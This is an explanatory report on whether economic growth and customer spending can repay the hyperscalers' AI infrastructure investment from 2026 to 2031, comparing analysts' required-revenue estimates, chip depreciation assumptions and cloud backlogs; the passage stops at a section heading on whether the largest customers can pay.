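# Whether Economic Growth Can Justify AI Investment, 2026 to 2031

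## How AI investment is meant to pay for itself

AI investment is what companies spend on the data centres, chips and power equipment that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Five American companies account for most of it: Amazon, Alphabet (owner of Google), Microsoft, Meta (owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Oracle. They are known as hyperscalers because they own computing at the largest scale. In 2022 the five spent about $155bn on long-lived assets of every kind. In 2026 they are on course to spend about $800bn, and AI accounts for most of the increase.

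Companies investing in AI expect to earn the money back from businesses that buy AI tools for their staff, people with monthly subscriptions, and advertisers. These customers' budgets grow and shrink with the economy, so the return depends on economic conditions as well as on how good the technology becomes. By about 2030, customers would together have to spend enough each year to justify the investment, and an economy of plausible size would have to be able to support that spending.

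### What an asset has to earn

When a company pays wages or an electricity bill, it subtracts the whole cost from that year's profit. Capital expenditure (capex) is money spent on long-lived assets, and the company spreads the cost over each asset's useful life, meaning the number of years for which the asset earns money. The yearly charge is called depreciation. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), gives the example of a $50,000 AI chip with a useful life of five years, which costs its owner $10,000 a year. The yearly cost would be $12,500 if the chip lasted four years and about $8,300 if it lasted six.

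Nobody yet knows which of these is right. According to Lee and Greenbaum, AI chips are usually estimated to last four to six years, compared with roughly 20 for data centre buildings and 25 or more for power equipment. A chip may still work after six years but earn too little to be worth running, because a newer one does the same job for far less. Most of the spending goes on the shorter-lived equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. A server that starts work in 2026 therefore has until about 2032 to repay its cost, and perhaps only until 2030, which is why the argument is mainly about the next five years.

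AI investment has to earn back more than its purchase price, because lenders want interest and shareholders want a return. The yearly rate they demand is the cost of capital, which rises with risk. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, assume a cost of capital of 15% a year above inflation for AI and 5% for the rest of the economy. They also assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year and other capital loses 7%. Together, these rates mean that $100 of AI equipment has to bring in $40 a year after power and staff costs, while $100 of ordinary capital has to bring in $12. The 15% is a judgement within a range of 10% to 25%, but at 10% the AI equipment would still have to bring in $35. Required revenue is the AI revenue that would repay a given amount of capex at a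 stated rate of return, and much of the dispute is about its size.

During a building boom, a very profitable company can have negative free cash flow, which is the cash from its operations that remains after capex. The company spends the cash for a new data centre at once, but deducts only the year's depreciation from its profit. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet was in this position in the third quarter of 2026. Its operations produced about $42.3bn of cash and its capex was $51.4bn. In the same quarter it sold $12.4bn of stock and borrowed $28.7bn by selling notes.

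### Two figures that are easy to mistake for revenue

Companies often report run rates, which scale the latest month's or quarter's revenue up to a full year. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, pointed to an annual run rate of half a trillion dollars (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026), which is quarterly revenue of $127.6bn (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026) times four. A run rate is a fair measure of a steady business, but when a business doubles every year, it is always well above what customers paid over the past twelve months. Microsoft's AI business had a run rate of $37bn in early 2026, up 123% in a year, so its sales over the previous twelve months must have been much lower.

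Backlog is the value of contracted sales that a cloud company has not yet delivered. At the end of March 2026 it stood at $627bn at Microsoft and $460bn at Google Cloud, according to Wachter and Wachter. The contracts run for years. Oracle expects to turn about half of its backlog into revenue within 36 months, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese-language account of the company's September 2026 earnings call. The value of a backlog also depends on whether customers can pay, and some of the biggest are young AI companies that will need much higher sales of their own to do so.

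### Where a customer's dollar goes

Suppose a law firm pays $100 a year for an AI assistant from an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains leading AI models and sells access to them. Running the assistant takes a great deal of computing, most of which the lab rents from a cloud company for $60 a year. If the chips for this service cost the cloud company $200 and last five years, that is $40 a year.

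Over five years the law firm pays $500. The lab reports $500 of revenue, the cloud company $300 and the chipmaker $200. Together they report $1,000 of "AI revenue", but only $500 came from outside the industry.

In the first year, the chipmaker books its whole $200 on delivery, the cloud company books $60 and the lab books $100, for a total of $360, while the law firm pays only $100. Because chip sales come before customers' payments, high chip revenue during the buildout shows how much customers will have to pay later, but is poor evidence that they are paying it now.

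The split in this example is invented, but the chain is real. Amazon has disclosed that OpenAI has committed to use about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own Trainium chips, starting in 2027, and that Anthropic has committed to secure up to five gigawatts. A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, which the industry uses to measure the size of data centres. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the OpenAI commitment alone implies $20–30bn of spending, at a building cost of $10–15bn per gigawatt. A cloud company that designs its own chips keeps some of the money that would otherwise go to Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Lee and Greenbaum put Nvidia's gross margin on data centre chips, the share of the price left after the cost of making them, at roughly 75%.

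A lab can pay its cloud bill with money raised from investors, in which case the cloud company reports real revenue with no end customer behind it yet. There may also be no separate AI sale. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that advertising brought in $63.1bn of Meta's $64.6bn of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Meta spent $34.9bn on capex that quarter, and for now most of any return has to come through higher advertising revenue. A figure for AI revenue therefore means little without knowing whether it comes from end customers, labs, cloud companies or chipmakers, and whether it covers a past year or scales up a single quarter to a full year.

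### How much the five companies spend

Company filings give a fairly good record of the spending. Wachter and Wachter compiled the series below, including the forecast for 2026 that they published in June. The last column updates that forecast with the guidance the companies gave when they reported results in September and October.

| Capex, $bn a year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, June forecast | 2026, latest guidance |
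|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | about 80 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 800–820 |

For 2022 to 2025 the Microsoft and Oracle figures cover financial years, which end in June and May.

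Fitzgerald calculates that the first four companies' guidance adds up to $720–740bn. The Next Web reported that Oracle spent $55.7bn in the year to May 2026, about $35bn of it in the second half. Oracle expects to spend $90–95bn in the year to May 2027, or no more than $70bn net of prepayments. Adding half of the $90–95bn to the $35bn gives an estimate of roughly $80bn for calendar 2026.

Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, but the climb that began in 2024 has not slowed. The four largest spenders' combined total was more than $210bn in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend $1tn in 2027.

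The series is a good guide to the scale of AI investment but only a rough guide to the exact amount. It includes capex unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1bn of the $78.7bn that the company spent in the third quarter. The series also excludes chips that Oracle's customers buy and supply for Oracle to run, as well as the $38bn that Elon Musk's xAI and the smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips spent in 2025. Accounting rules don't define capex, so each company measures it slightly differently, mainly in how it treats leased equipment. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline for 2026, $765bn, is close to the June forecast but doesn't confirm it, because the two measure different things. Lee and Greenbaum start from expected sales of Nvidia chips and work out the buildings and power that those chips need, whoever pays.

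To judge whether $800bn is a lot, economists compare it with gross domestic product. Nominal GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, at that year's prices; real GDP removes inflation. To avoid the double counting described above, statisticians leave out whatever one producer buys from another and uses up in production, such as the lab's cloud bill. They include a data centre because it lasts, and they count it in the year it is built, whether or not it ever earns anything.

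Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capex at 0.6% of US GDP in 2022, 0.8% in 2024, 1.2% in 2025 and a forecast 2.4% in 2026. The latest guidance raises the 2026 figure to about 2.6%. Investment in telecommunications in the late 1990s, a boom that ended badly for many of its investors, peaked at about 1.5%. The GDP figure for 2026 is a projection that assumes 3% nominal growth, though faster growth would barely change the ratio. A larger problem is that the ratio divides the companies' worldwide spending by US output alone, so the share of American output that goes into building AI is lower than 2.6%. The ratio is useful for comparing years, but it does not measure what AI contributes to American growth.

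### Where the economy comes in

The economy and the AI build-out depend on each other through three links. The most obvious is customers' budgets. Firms pay for AI out of revenue and households out of income, and both tend to cut spending in a recession.

The economy also supplies the funds for building. For years the large companies could pay for their data centres with cash from their older businesses, but they now have much less to spare. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $62bn for the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from $209bn a year earlier. Lenders and shareholders have to fund whatever the companies' own operations cannot cover, and their willingness to do so depends on interest rates, share prices and their confidence in the first link.

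Building AI infrastructure also lifts the economy, because construction crews, electricians and equipment makers spend the wages and profits they earn from it. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI spending accounted for about a fifth of US real GDP growth over the year to the end of 2025. So the growth that is supposed to help customers pay for AI comes partly from the investment that their payments are supposed to recoup, and cutting that investment would also leave customers less able to pay.

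People who accept these figures still disagree about whether the investment can pay for itself. Some think the required revenue is too large, because the chips wear out within a few years and customers would have to raise their spending on AI faster than a normally growing economy allows. If they are right, the companies will have to cut back their investment, and shareholders and lenders will bear the losses.

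Others think the revenue is achievable. They cite Google Cloud's revenue, which doubled in a year, contracts that customers have signed years ahead, and statements such as the one by Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply.

Wachter and Wachter take a third position and treat the spending as a sign of a productivity boom. They argue that profit-seeking companies would commit such sums only if they believed the AI sector had become about 2.7 times as productive. On this view, the economy of 2030 will be larger than ordinary forecasts predict, so it makes little sense to measure the required revenue against an economy unchanged by AI.

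## The view that the required revenue is too large

Most people who think the required revenue is too large expect AI to be useful, and even very profitable in the end, but doubt that the revenue will come soon enough. In November 2026, Mark Zandi of Moody's, a credit rating and research company, compared AI to the early internet, whose investors were right about its economic potential, though many of them lost money anyway (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*). If customers take until 2035 to make full use of AI, their spending will come too late to pay for chips bought in 2026.

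### How to calculate required revenue

The calculation starts with a given amount of capex and finds the revenue that would repay it. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the calculation discounts it, which means converting it to its value today. For example, a company that could earn 10% a year elsewhere would value a payment of $110 due in a year at $100 now. The required revenue is the stream of payments whose discounted values add up to the capex.

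Chips that cost $100 and last five years must earn $26.38 a year to return 10%. Discounted at that rate, the five payments are worth $23.98, $21.80, $19.82, $18.02 and $16.38, which add up to $100. The table shows the yearly figure for other chip lifetimes and rates of return. All of these figures exclude the cost of power, staff and tax.

| Useful life of $100 of chips | No return | 10% return | 15% return |
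|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $33 | $40 | $44 |
| 4 years | $25 | $32 | $35 |
| 5 years | $20 | $26 | $30 |
| 6 years | $17 | $23 | $26 |

Raising the return from 10% to 15% on five-year chips adds about $3 a year, while shortening the life from five years to three adds $14. (The $40 that follows from Wachter and Wachter's assumptions is a first-year figure, which falls by a quarter each year as the equipment loses value. The figures here stay level.)

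Level payments suit a chip that is in heavy use from the day it arrives. If the five-year chips bring in only $10 in their first year, perhaps because customers are still trying out the service, they must bring in $31.55 in each of the other four years to earn a 10% return. If they bring in nothing in the first year, the required revenue is $34.70 in each later year, and after two years without revenue it is $48.66 in each of the remaining three. A slow start raises the revenue needed later because the chips age on the same schedule whether or not customers are paying to use them.

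Revenue must also cover running costs. If power, staff and the rest take half of it, customers have to pay about $53 a year, or $264 over five years, for $100 of chips. Tax adds less. A 21% tax on profit, with the cost of the chips deducted evenly over five years, raises the $26.38 a year to about $28. If the company can deduct the whole cost at once against profits from its other businesses, the figure stays at $26.38.

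### What Bernstein and Cummings found

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Joe Biden, and Ryan Cummings are economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Their *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (September 2026) applied this method to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. Since 2024 the six companies had spent about $1.2tn on AI infrastructure and taken in $277bn of AI revenue. To justify that spending, they would need $2.4–3.8tn of revenue over six years, including $520–850bn next year.

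The required revenue is three or four times what the companies earn from AI now. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) describes the task as tripling or quadrupling AI revenue in each of the next ten years. This must mean that revenue reaches the higher level and stays there, because revenue that tripled every year for ten years would end up about 59,000 times as large.

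Bernstein and Cummings also estimate that repaying the companies' forecast AI capex of $5.7tn for 2026 to 2030 would take $13.1–18.7tn of revenue over ten years. The $5.7tn overlaps with the $1.2tn, so the two cannot be added. The five largest spenders' capex of all kinds was only $607bn in 2024 and 2025 combined, so the $1.2tn must include a good deal of spending from 2026.

Each dollar of the forecast capex therefore requires $2.30–3.30 of revenue. This range includes the $2.64 from the small example above, where running costs took half of revenue, so the result does not depend on unusual assumptions.

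The required revenue depends mostly on a few assumptions. The discount rate is each company's weighted average cost of capital, which averages the returns to lenders and shareholders in proportion to the money each group has put in. Chips are assumed to last five to six years. In a follow-up the next month, *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026), Bernstein and Cummings listed taxes, discount rates, depreciation schedules and the path of revenue among the judgment calls in this kind of work.

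They call their assumptions generous, which is fair for the discount rate and the chips. A company's average cost of capital reflects its steady profits from search advertising, online shopping or office software, so it is probably lower than the return investors would demand for funding an AI data centre on its own. The assumed chip life of five to six years is towards the long end of estimates. Peck points out that the analysis also assumes the cost of capital will not rise much, although interest rates are rising.

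The revenue estimate is less certain and could be too low. Meta earns its return on AI mainly through advertising, so anyone counting AI revenue has to guess how much of Meta's advertising revenue AI caused. A higher guess would narrow the gap, but it would have to be much higher to close it, because the gap is more than $900bn.

The companies have also not yet spent most of the $5.7tn. If sales disappoint, they can cancel projects, which would reduce the revenue they need. The estimate can still establish that the forecast spending is incompatible with ordinary revenue growth, so one of them has to change. Bernstein and Cummings expect the spending to fall, along with share prices, as investors gradually see that the profits are taking too long.

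They expect a delay because factories gained little from electricity until their owners worked out how to rearrange the factory floor around it, and the gains from railways and the internet also arrived years after the inventions. Electric motors and railway tracks stayed useful long enough for customers to adapt, but AI chips have a much shorter useful life. Cummings told Peck that he expects trillions of dollars of profit eventually, "just not in this super-accelerated timeline".

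### Other estimates for 2030 and after

Callum Williams, a journalist at *The Economist*, has compared separate estimates by several analysts, including Bernstein and Cummings. The estimates are similar and imply that the companies would need an additional $2.4–3.0tn a year in AI revenue by 2030, five to six times what they make now on the broadest assumptions. Bernstein and Cummings described their own estimate as low compared with the others.

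Their September analysis had much larger multiples, of 13 to 45, but on a different basis. "Five to six times" compares annual revenue in 2030 with annual revenue now. The multiple grows when the requirement is added up over more years. For example, the ten-year requirement of $13.1–18.7tn is 47 to 68 times the $277bn earned since 2024, but averages only $1.3–1.9tn a year.

The dollar figures are a safer guide than the multiples, which depend on the estimate of current revenue. If $2.4–3.0tn is five to six times current revenue, current revenue is around $500bn a year. But the September analysis's requirement for next year implies that its six companies earn only about $170–210bn a year from AI. The $500bn figure must cover more companies or count more of the six companies' sales as AI revenue. With the lower estimate, the multiple would be 11 to 17.

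In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt costs about $41bn. A campus a fifth of that size costs $8.2bn, made up of $5.6bn for computing equipment, $2.2bn for the data centre itself and $0.4bn for power infrastructure. He then adds up the American projects, whoever owns them, instead of starting from the companies.

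In the October version of his model, companies invest nearly $9tn in the United States from 2025 to 2032 and end the period with 188 gigawatts of new capacity running. According to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity*, that capacity would need $3.55tn of revenue a year once fully operating. This assumes a 10% return before any borrowing, equipment that lasts six years, and half of revenue left over after operating costs. If only a third were left over, the requirement would be $5.38tn. His September version, which included spending on projects that would open after 2032, had $10.3tn of investment and a revenue requirement of $3.725tn a year.

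The highest estimate of required revenue is $6tn a year by 2031, from the consultancy Bain's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026). Cooter (2026), in *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*, explains that Bain expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5tn by 2031 and gets its figure by assuming that capex is about a quarter of revenue. Bain thinks today's consumer and business markets for AI could be worth up to $1.8tn a year by then. The other $4.2tn would have to come from new markets, and Bain suggests AI in search, self-driving vehicles and drones, robotics, and new products such as medicines.

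A fixed ratio doesn't account for how long the assets last or what return investors want. Under the small example's assumptions of five-year chips, a 10% return and running costs equal to half of revenue, a company that spent $1.5tn every year would need about $4tn in annual revenue. The revenue needed in 2031 would be lower, because spending in earlier years would have been lower. Bain's $6tn is better treated as an upper bound.

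| Estimate | What it covers | Capex | Required revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and Cummings | Six companies | $5.7tn in total, 2026–2030 | $13.1–18.7tn in total over ten years |
| Williams's comparison | Several analysts' estimates | Varies | $2.4–3.0tn a year by 2030 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October version | AI capacity built in the US by 2032 | Nearly $9tn in total, 2025–2032 | $3.55tn a year once fully running |
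| Quinn, for Bain | AI infrastructure spending | $1.5tn a year by 2031 | $6tn a year by 2031 |

Separate teams made these calculations, but they used similar capex forecasts and similar assumptions about how long equipment lasts. Their agreement is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but much weaker evidence that the capex will happen.

Marin Ivezic, a technology commentator, converts required revenue of $2.5tn a year into jobs in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (2026). The total depends on how much of AI's value the sellers keep. It is 25 million jobs if they receive $100,000 a year for each job's worth of work, and 250 million if they receive $10,000.

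### How long the chips earn money

Goldman Sachs lists the economic useful life of AI chips first among the assumptions that determine how much capital the build-out needs. In Van Nieuwerburgh's model, cutting the life of the equipment from six years to three raises the required revenue from $3.55tn a year to $5.7tn. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that $431bn of AI capex would need $180bn of revenue a year to pay for itself in five years, or $276bn a year if the chips lasted three.

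Microsoft, Amazon and Meta depreciate their computing equipment over five to six years. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, argues that AI chips last only one to three. It cites, among other evidence, a senior Google architect who told the trade press anonymously that AI chips running at 60–70% of capacity last one to two years, and three at most, because of heat and electrical stress.

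Nvidia's GB200, introduced in 2024, runs AI models four to five times as fast as the H100, introduced in 2022. By the paper's estimate, producing the same amount of text on three-year-old H100s costs about five times as much. If chips have shorter useful lives as a result, the $800bn shortfall in yearly revenue that Bain forecast for 2030 grows to more than $1.5tn.

The evidence on wear is thin because it comes from one anonymous engineer, reported secondhand. The figures on obsolescence are stronger, but they don't show that an old chip stops making money. Its owner has already paid for it and will keep running it as long as customers pay more than its power and staff cost. When computing is scarce, as Microsoft said it still was in October 2026, customers will rent old chips as well as new ones.

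That helps the companies only while the scarcity lasts. Van Nieuwerburgh accepts that "today's shortage can support attractive pricing", but he adds that it does not show what prices will be after the data centres now under construction have opened. By then the old chips will be competing with many newer ones. The H100s that companies installed in 2023 reached the paper's three-year limit in 2026, so figures on how many are still in use, and at what price, would settle much of the argument.

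A chip will most likely earn less each year rather than stop earning on a particular date. Its owner therefore needs most of the revenue in the early years, when customers are still deciding what to use AI for. If the revenue from $100 of five-year chips falls by 30% a year, the chips have to bring in about $45 in their first year and $11 in their fifth to give a 10% return.

The number of years over which a company spreads the cost of its chips affects its reported profit but not the cash that the chips bring in. Suppose $100 of chips last three years and the owner spreads the cost over six. The accounts show a cost of about $17 a year instead of the true $33, and then a loss of $50 when the owner scraps the chips. The Georgetown paper calls the temporary boost to profit a "capital subsidy" because it allows large companies to sell AI cheaply and still look healthy while they win customers.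 If the paper is right about chip lives, losses around the end of the decade will cancel out part of the profit that companies are reporting now.

*Moat or Mirage*, by the investment firm Research Affiliates, describes much of the capex as churn. If companies have to replace their chips every few years, a large part of each year's spending only maintains existing capacity and is closer to a running cost. The analysis suggests that companies may keep spending anyway because each fears that falling behind its rivals would cost more than building too much.

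Investors' valuations depend heavily on the same unknown. In *从故事到估值*, the Chinese research outlet 坦途宏观 (2026) built a simple model of the hyperscalers' and labs' AI businesses, which it says the market values at $5.5tn. In its neutral case, shortening the life of the computing equipment from four years to a little over three cuts the value by about 70%. Each year of delay before demand takes off cuts it by another $0.3–0.8tn.

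### Earlier estimates, and what revenue has done since

People have been making this argument since the boom began. In June 2024 David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published *AI's $600B Question*. He took Nvidia's chip sales, then heading for about $150bn a year, and doubled them to cover buildings, energy and other data centre costs. He then doubled the result so that the businesses using the chips could keep a gross margin of 50%. By this calculation, they would need $600bn of revenue to pay for one year's chips and the related data centre costs, without any return on the investment.

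The bank J.P. Morgan reached a similar number by another route. It estimated that big technology companies would need on the order of $650bn of AI revenue a year to justify $5tn of infrastructure spending up to 2030, as The Economist reported in *Investors bet on AI boom*. The estimate was for a 10% return, according to *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, an investor's essay from 2026. The revenue comes to $13 a year for every $100 spent, so the average asset would have to earn money for more than 15 years to give that return, even with no power or staff to pay for. Chips cannot earn money for that long, though buildings can, so $650bn looks too low.

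In *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (September 2025), Bain said the industry would need $2tn of yearly revenue by 2030. Bain calculated that even if American companies moved all the computing they run themselves to the cloud and put everything they saved by using AI into new data centres, the world would still be $800bn a year short. The forecast assumed about $500bn of capex a year by 2030. The five hyperscalers passed that level in 2026, and within a year Bain had raised its requirement to $6tn.

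Revenue has grown very fast too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye) reports that OpenAI's run rate went from $13bn in August 2025 to more than $40bn a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1bn to $9bn during 2025 and had reportedly reached $65bn by the end of July 2026. These are run rates, and Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was $4.6bn, about half its run rate at the end of that year.

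So far the growth has come with heavy losses. In their October piece, Bernstein and Cummings calculate that in 2025 Anthropic lost more than $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60. That was more than double Uber's rate of loss in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. OpenAI lost roughly three-quarters as much in a single year as Uber lost in eight.

They doubt that the labs can soon make up these losses from their customers. Some businesses have begun to cut their AI bills, and large firms such as AT&T are moving work to free open-source models. If the labs lost customers to those models, the hyperscalers would lose in two ways, since they rent computing to the labs and own stakes in them. Anthropic's 2026 results may weaken this part of the case. According to Peck, the company has told investors to expect profitable quarters.

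In the year that Bain tripled its estimate of the required revenue, OpenAI's run rate also tripled and Anthropic's grew faster. But their combined run rate started below $25bn and has risen by roughly $80–90bn, while Bain's estimate rose by $4tn.

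## The view that the revenue is within reach

In September 2026, Goldman Sachs's internet and technology research team, led by Eric Sheridan, published the most detailed case that AI can earn enough. Bernstein and Cummings had added up forecast spending to 2030, while Sheridan's team took only the AI capex of 2026 and 2027 and calculated how much revenue it must bring in from 2028 to 2030. They arrived at $1.42tn, or about $474bn a year, and think the companies can earn it.

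### Goldman's calculation

The calculation covers $1.73tn of capex by six companies. 赵's Chinese-language account of the research, *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, breaks this down into $470bn for Alphabet, $424bn for Amazon, $327bn for Microsoft, $309bn for Meta, $165bn for Oracle and $31bn for SpaceX.

Goldman assumes that a gigawatt of capacity costs about $42bn, so the $1.73tn buys about 41 gigawatts. About 70% of the money, $1.21tn, goes on servers, chips and networking equipment with a useful life of five years. The other $518bn goes on land and buildings with a useful life of 15 years. Depreciation is therefore $242bn a year for the equipment and about $35bn for the buildings, or roughly $276bn in total.

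The companies also need a profit, which Goldman sets at $129.5bn a year after tax (15% of $863bn), or about $164bn before tax. Power, staff and maintenance cost $836m a year per gigawatt, or about $34bn for all 41 gigawatts. Depreciation, profit and running costs together come to about $474bn a year.

Goldman expects customers to use 60% of the data centres' capacity in 2028, 80% in 2029 and 85% in 2030. The companies need about $11.6bn a year for each gigawatt they build, or roughly $15.5bn for each gigawatt in use.

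Goldman also varied the return from zero to 30% and the cost of a gigawatt from $34bn to $51bn. The required revenue then ranges from about $0.9tn to $1.9tn over the three years. Nearly all of that range comes from the return, because a higher cost per gigawatt means the same money buys fewer gigawatts. With no return, the companies would need about $300bn a year. 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026) reports that Ryan Hammond, another Goldman analyst, gave the same break-even figure that month.

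The range is based on a five-year useful life for the chips. If they lasted only three years, depreciation would rise to about $438bn a year and the required revenue to $1.9tn, even at Goldman's 15%. Many of the chips would also stop generating revenue before 2030, so the companies would have to collect most of the money sooner.

### What the 15% is a percentage of

The $863bn in the profit calculation is half of the $1.73tn. 张 explains in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, another Chinese-language account, that Goldman calculates the 15% return on average yearly capex in 2026 and 2027. Investors would normally measure their return against all the money they had put in.

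A 15% return on the full $1.73tn is about $260bn a year after tax, which brings the required revenue to about $640bn a year, or $1.9tn over three years. This is the top of Goldman's own range, because 30% of one year's spending equals 15% of two years' spending.

That version sets the required revenue too high. Equipment loses value as it ages, so an owner who still makes 15% of the original price in the fifth year is earning far more than 15% on what the equipment is then worth. Discounting the payments, as in the previous section, corrects for this. Suppose revenue stays level for five years and the buildings are then worth the two-thirds of their cost that the companies have not yet depreciated. Goldman's $474bn a year gives a return of about 10%, and $640bn gives about 20%. A return of 15% requires about $550bn a year.

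| Return on the $1.73tn | Revenue needed per year | Revenue needed, 2028–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | about $0.3tn | about $0.9tn |
| Goldman's 15%, on average yearly capex | $0.47tn | $1.42tn |
| 15%, with payments discounted | $0.55tn | $1.65tn |
| 15% of the full cost every year | $0.64tn | $1.9tn |

The correction adds between a sixth and a third to Goldman's requirement. That is much less than the gap between Goldman and the sceptics, but it matters when the requirement is compared with signed customer contracts.

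### Signed contracts

Goldman's main evidence that the revenue will come is backlog. At the end of June 2026, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a combined backlog of about $1.69tn, up 152% in a year. Goldman calculates that to earn its 15% return on their share of the capex, the three need $1.00tn of revenue from 2028 to 2030, which is 59% of that backlog.

The table shows the same comparison for each company. The last column applies the strictest version of the return, 15% of the full cost every year. The September backlog figures come from *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026), which took them from company filings.

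| | Backlog, end of September 2026 | Revenue needed as a share of June backlog, Goldman's version | Same, strictest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $578bn | 68% | 92% |
| Microsoft | $677bn | 40% | 54% |
| Alphabet | $561bn | 78% | 105% |
| All three | about $1.82tn | 59% | 80% |

Under the strictest version the three companies together still have more than enough contracts, but Alphabet does not.

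The comparison favours the companies because it leaves out when the revenue arrives. Google expects to deliver just over 55% of its backlog within 24 months, so much of that money will come in by early 2028. Amazon's contracts have an average of 6.1 years left, so a good part of its backlog will arrive after 2030. Data centres built before 2026 will also deliver some of the backlog. Microsoft's figure covers all its commercial contracts, including office software.

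Goldman calls the comparison conservative for a different reason: it assumes customers sign no new contracts. Backlog had been growing by more than 10% a quarter, but from June to September it grew by about 7%, if both totals count the same things. That is still fast, and one quarter is too short to tell whether signings are slowing for good.

The backlog figures don't cover Meta, which has no large cloud business and accounts for $309bn of the capex. Its share of Goldman's requirement is about $85bn a year, and most of that would have to come from advertising. Meta's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $53bn higher than a year earlier. Two more years of such growth would cover the requirement if AI produced most of the added revenue.

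### What the clouds sell now

The cloud businesses are already growing fast enough to make Goldman's figure plausible. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, gives third-quarter revenue of $46.0bn for Amazon Web Services (AWS), up 39%; $33.2bn for Microsoft's Azure, up 48%; and $30.7bn for Google Cloud, up 103%. Azure's revenue is approximate, because Sean lists the dollar figure as undisclosed.

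Together the three are selling at a rate of about $440bn a year, $157bn more than a year earlier. If their sales keep rising by $157bn a year, they would take in about $1.35tn more from 2028 to 2030 than if sales stayed at the present level. That would cover the $1.00tn in Goldman's version and just about cover the strictest version. However, some of the extra revenue would come from data centres that the companies build after 2027, which have their own costs to repay.

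Amazon expects to do better than this. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS sales to grow by 40% in each of the next two years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That would raise AWS's run rate from $184bn to about $360bn by late 2028.

LPL (2026), an American brokerage, modelled the cloud business of an average hyperscaler. It found a return on invested capital in the mid-teens if revenue grows by more than 30% a year from 2025 to 2030, which would nearly quadruple it. The three clouds' combined revenue grew by about 56% in the year to September, so they are ahead of that pace for now.

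Cloud profit margins are also high enough for Goldman's calculation, which requires about 35% of revenue to be operating profit. In the third quarter, AWS's operating margin was 38.7% and Google Cloud's was 36.2%, up from 23.7% a year earlier. These margins may overstate how profitable AI is, since both businesses also sell a great deal of ordinary storage and computing. Depreciation on the equipment bought in 2026 has also barely begun to reduce their profits.

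All three companies told investors in October that they could not add capacity fast enough. Jassy said customers take up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it, and Google said it was short of supply. Goldman notes that computing prices are well above the long-run prices it assumes. According to 张, the three clouds have already raised some prices.

A shortage shows that customers want more computing at today's prices, but it can have causes other than growing demand. For example, some of the data centre capacity that Microsoft had arranged to get from other companies arrived late, which would have left it short even if demand had been flat.

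Company executives have also described the returns on the equipment itself. Amazon told investors that its servers and networking equipment pay for themselves in about three years and last five to six. If the income is the same each year, that is a return of about 20–24% a year. Oracle put the return on its large projects at the high end of a 20–30% range, and SpaceX said that its AI computing pays for itself in about a year. These figures come from companies that need investors' support for their spending, and describe a period when computing is scarce.

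AI sales are also worth less to a company when they replace its existing sales. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 19% in the first, and Chittum reports that investors feared AI was reducing search sales. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it announced its results, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Goldman's $1.42tn must be additional revenue, so any search advertising that AI displaces would have to be subtracted from the total.

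### Whether the largest customers can pay

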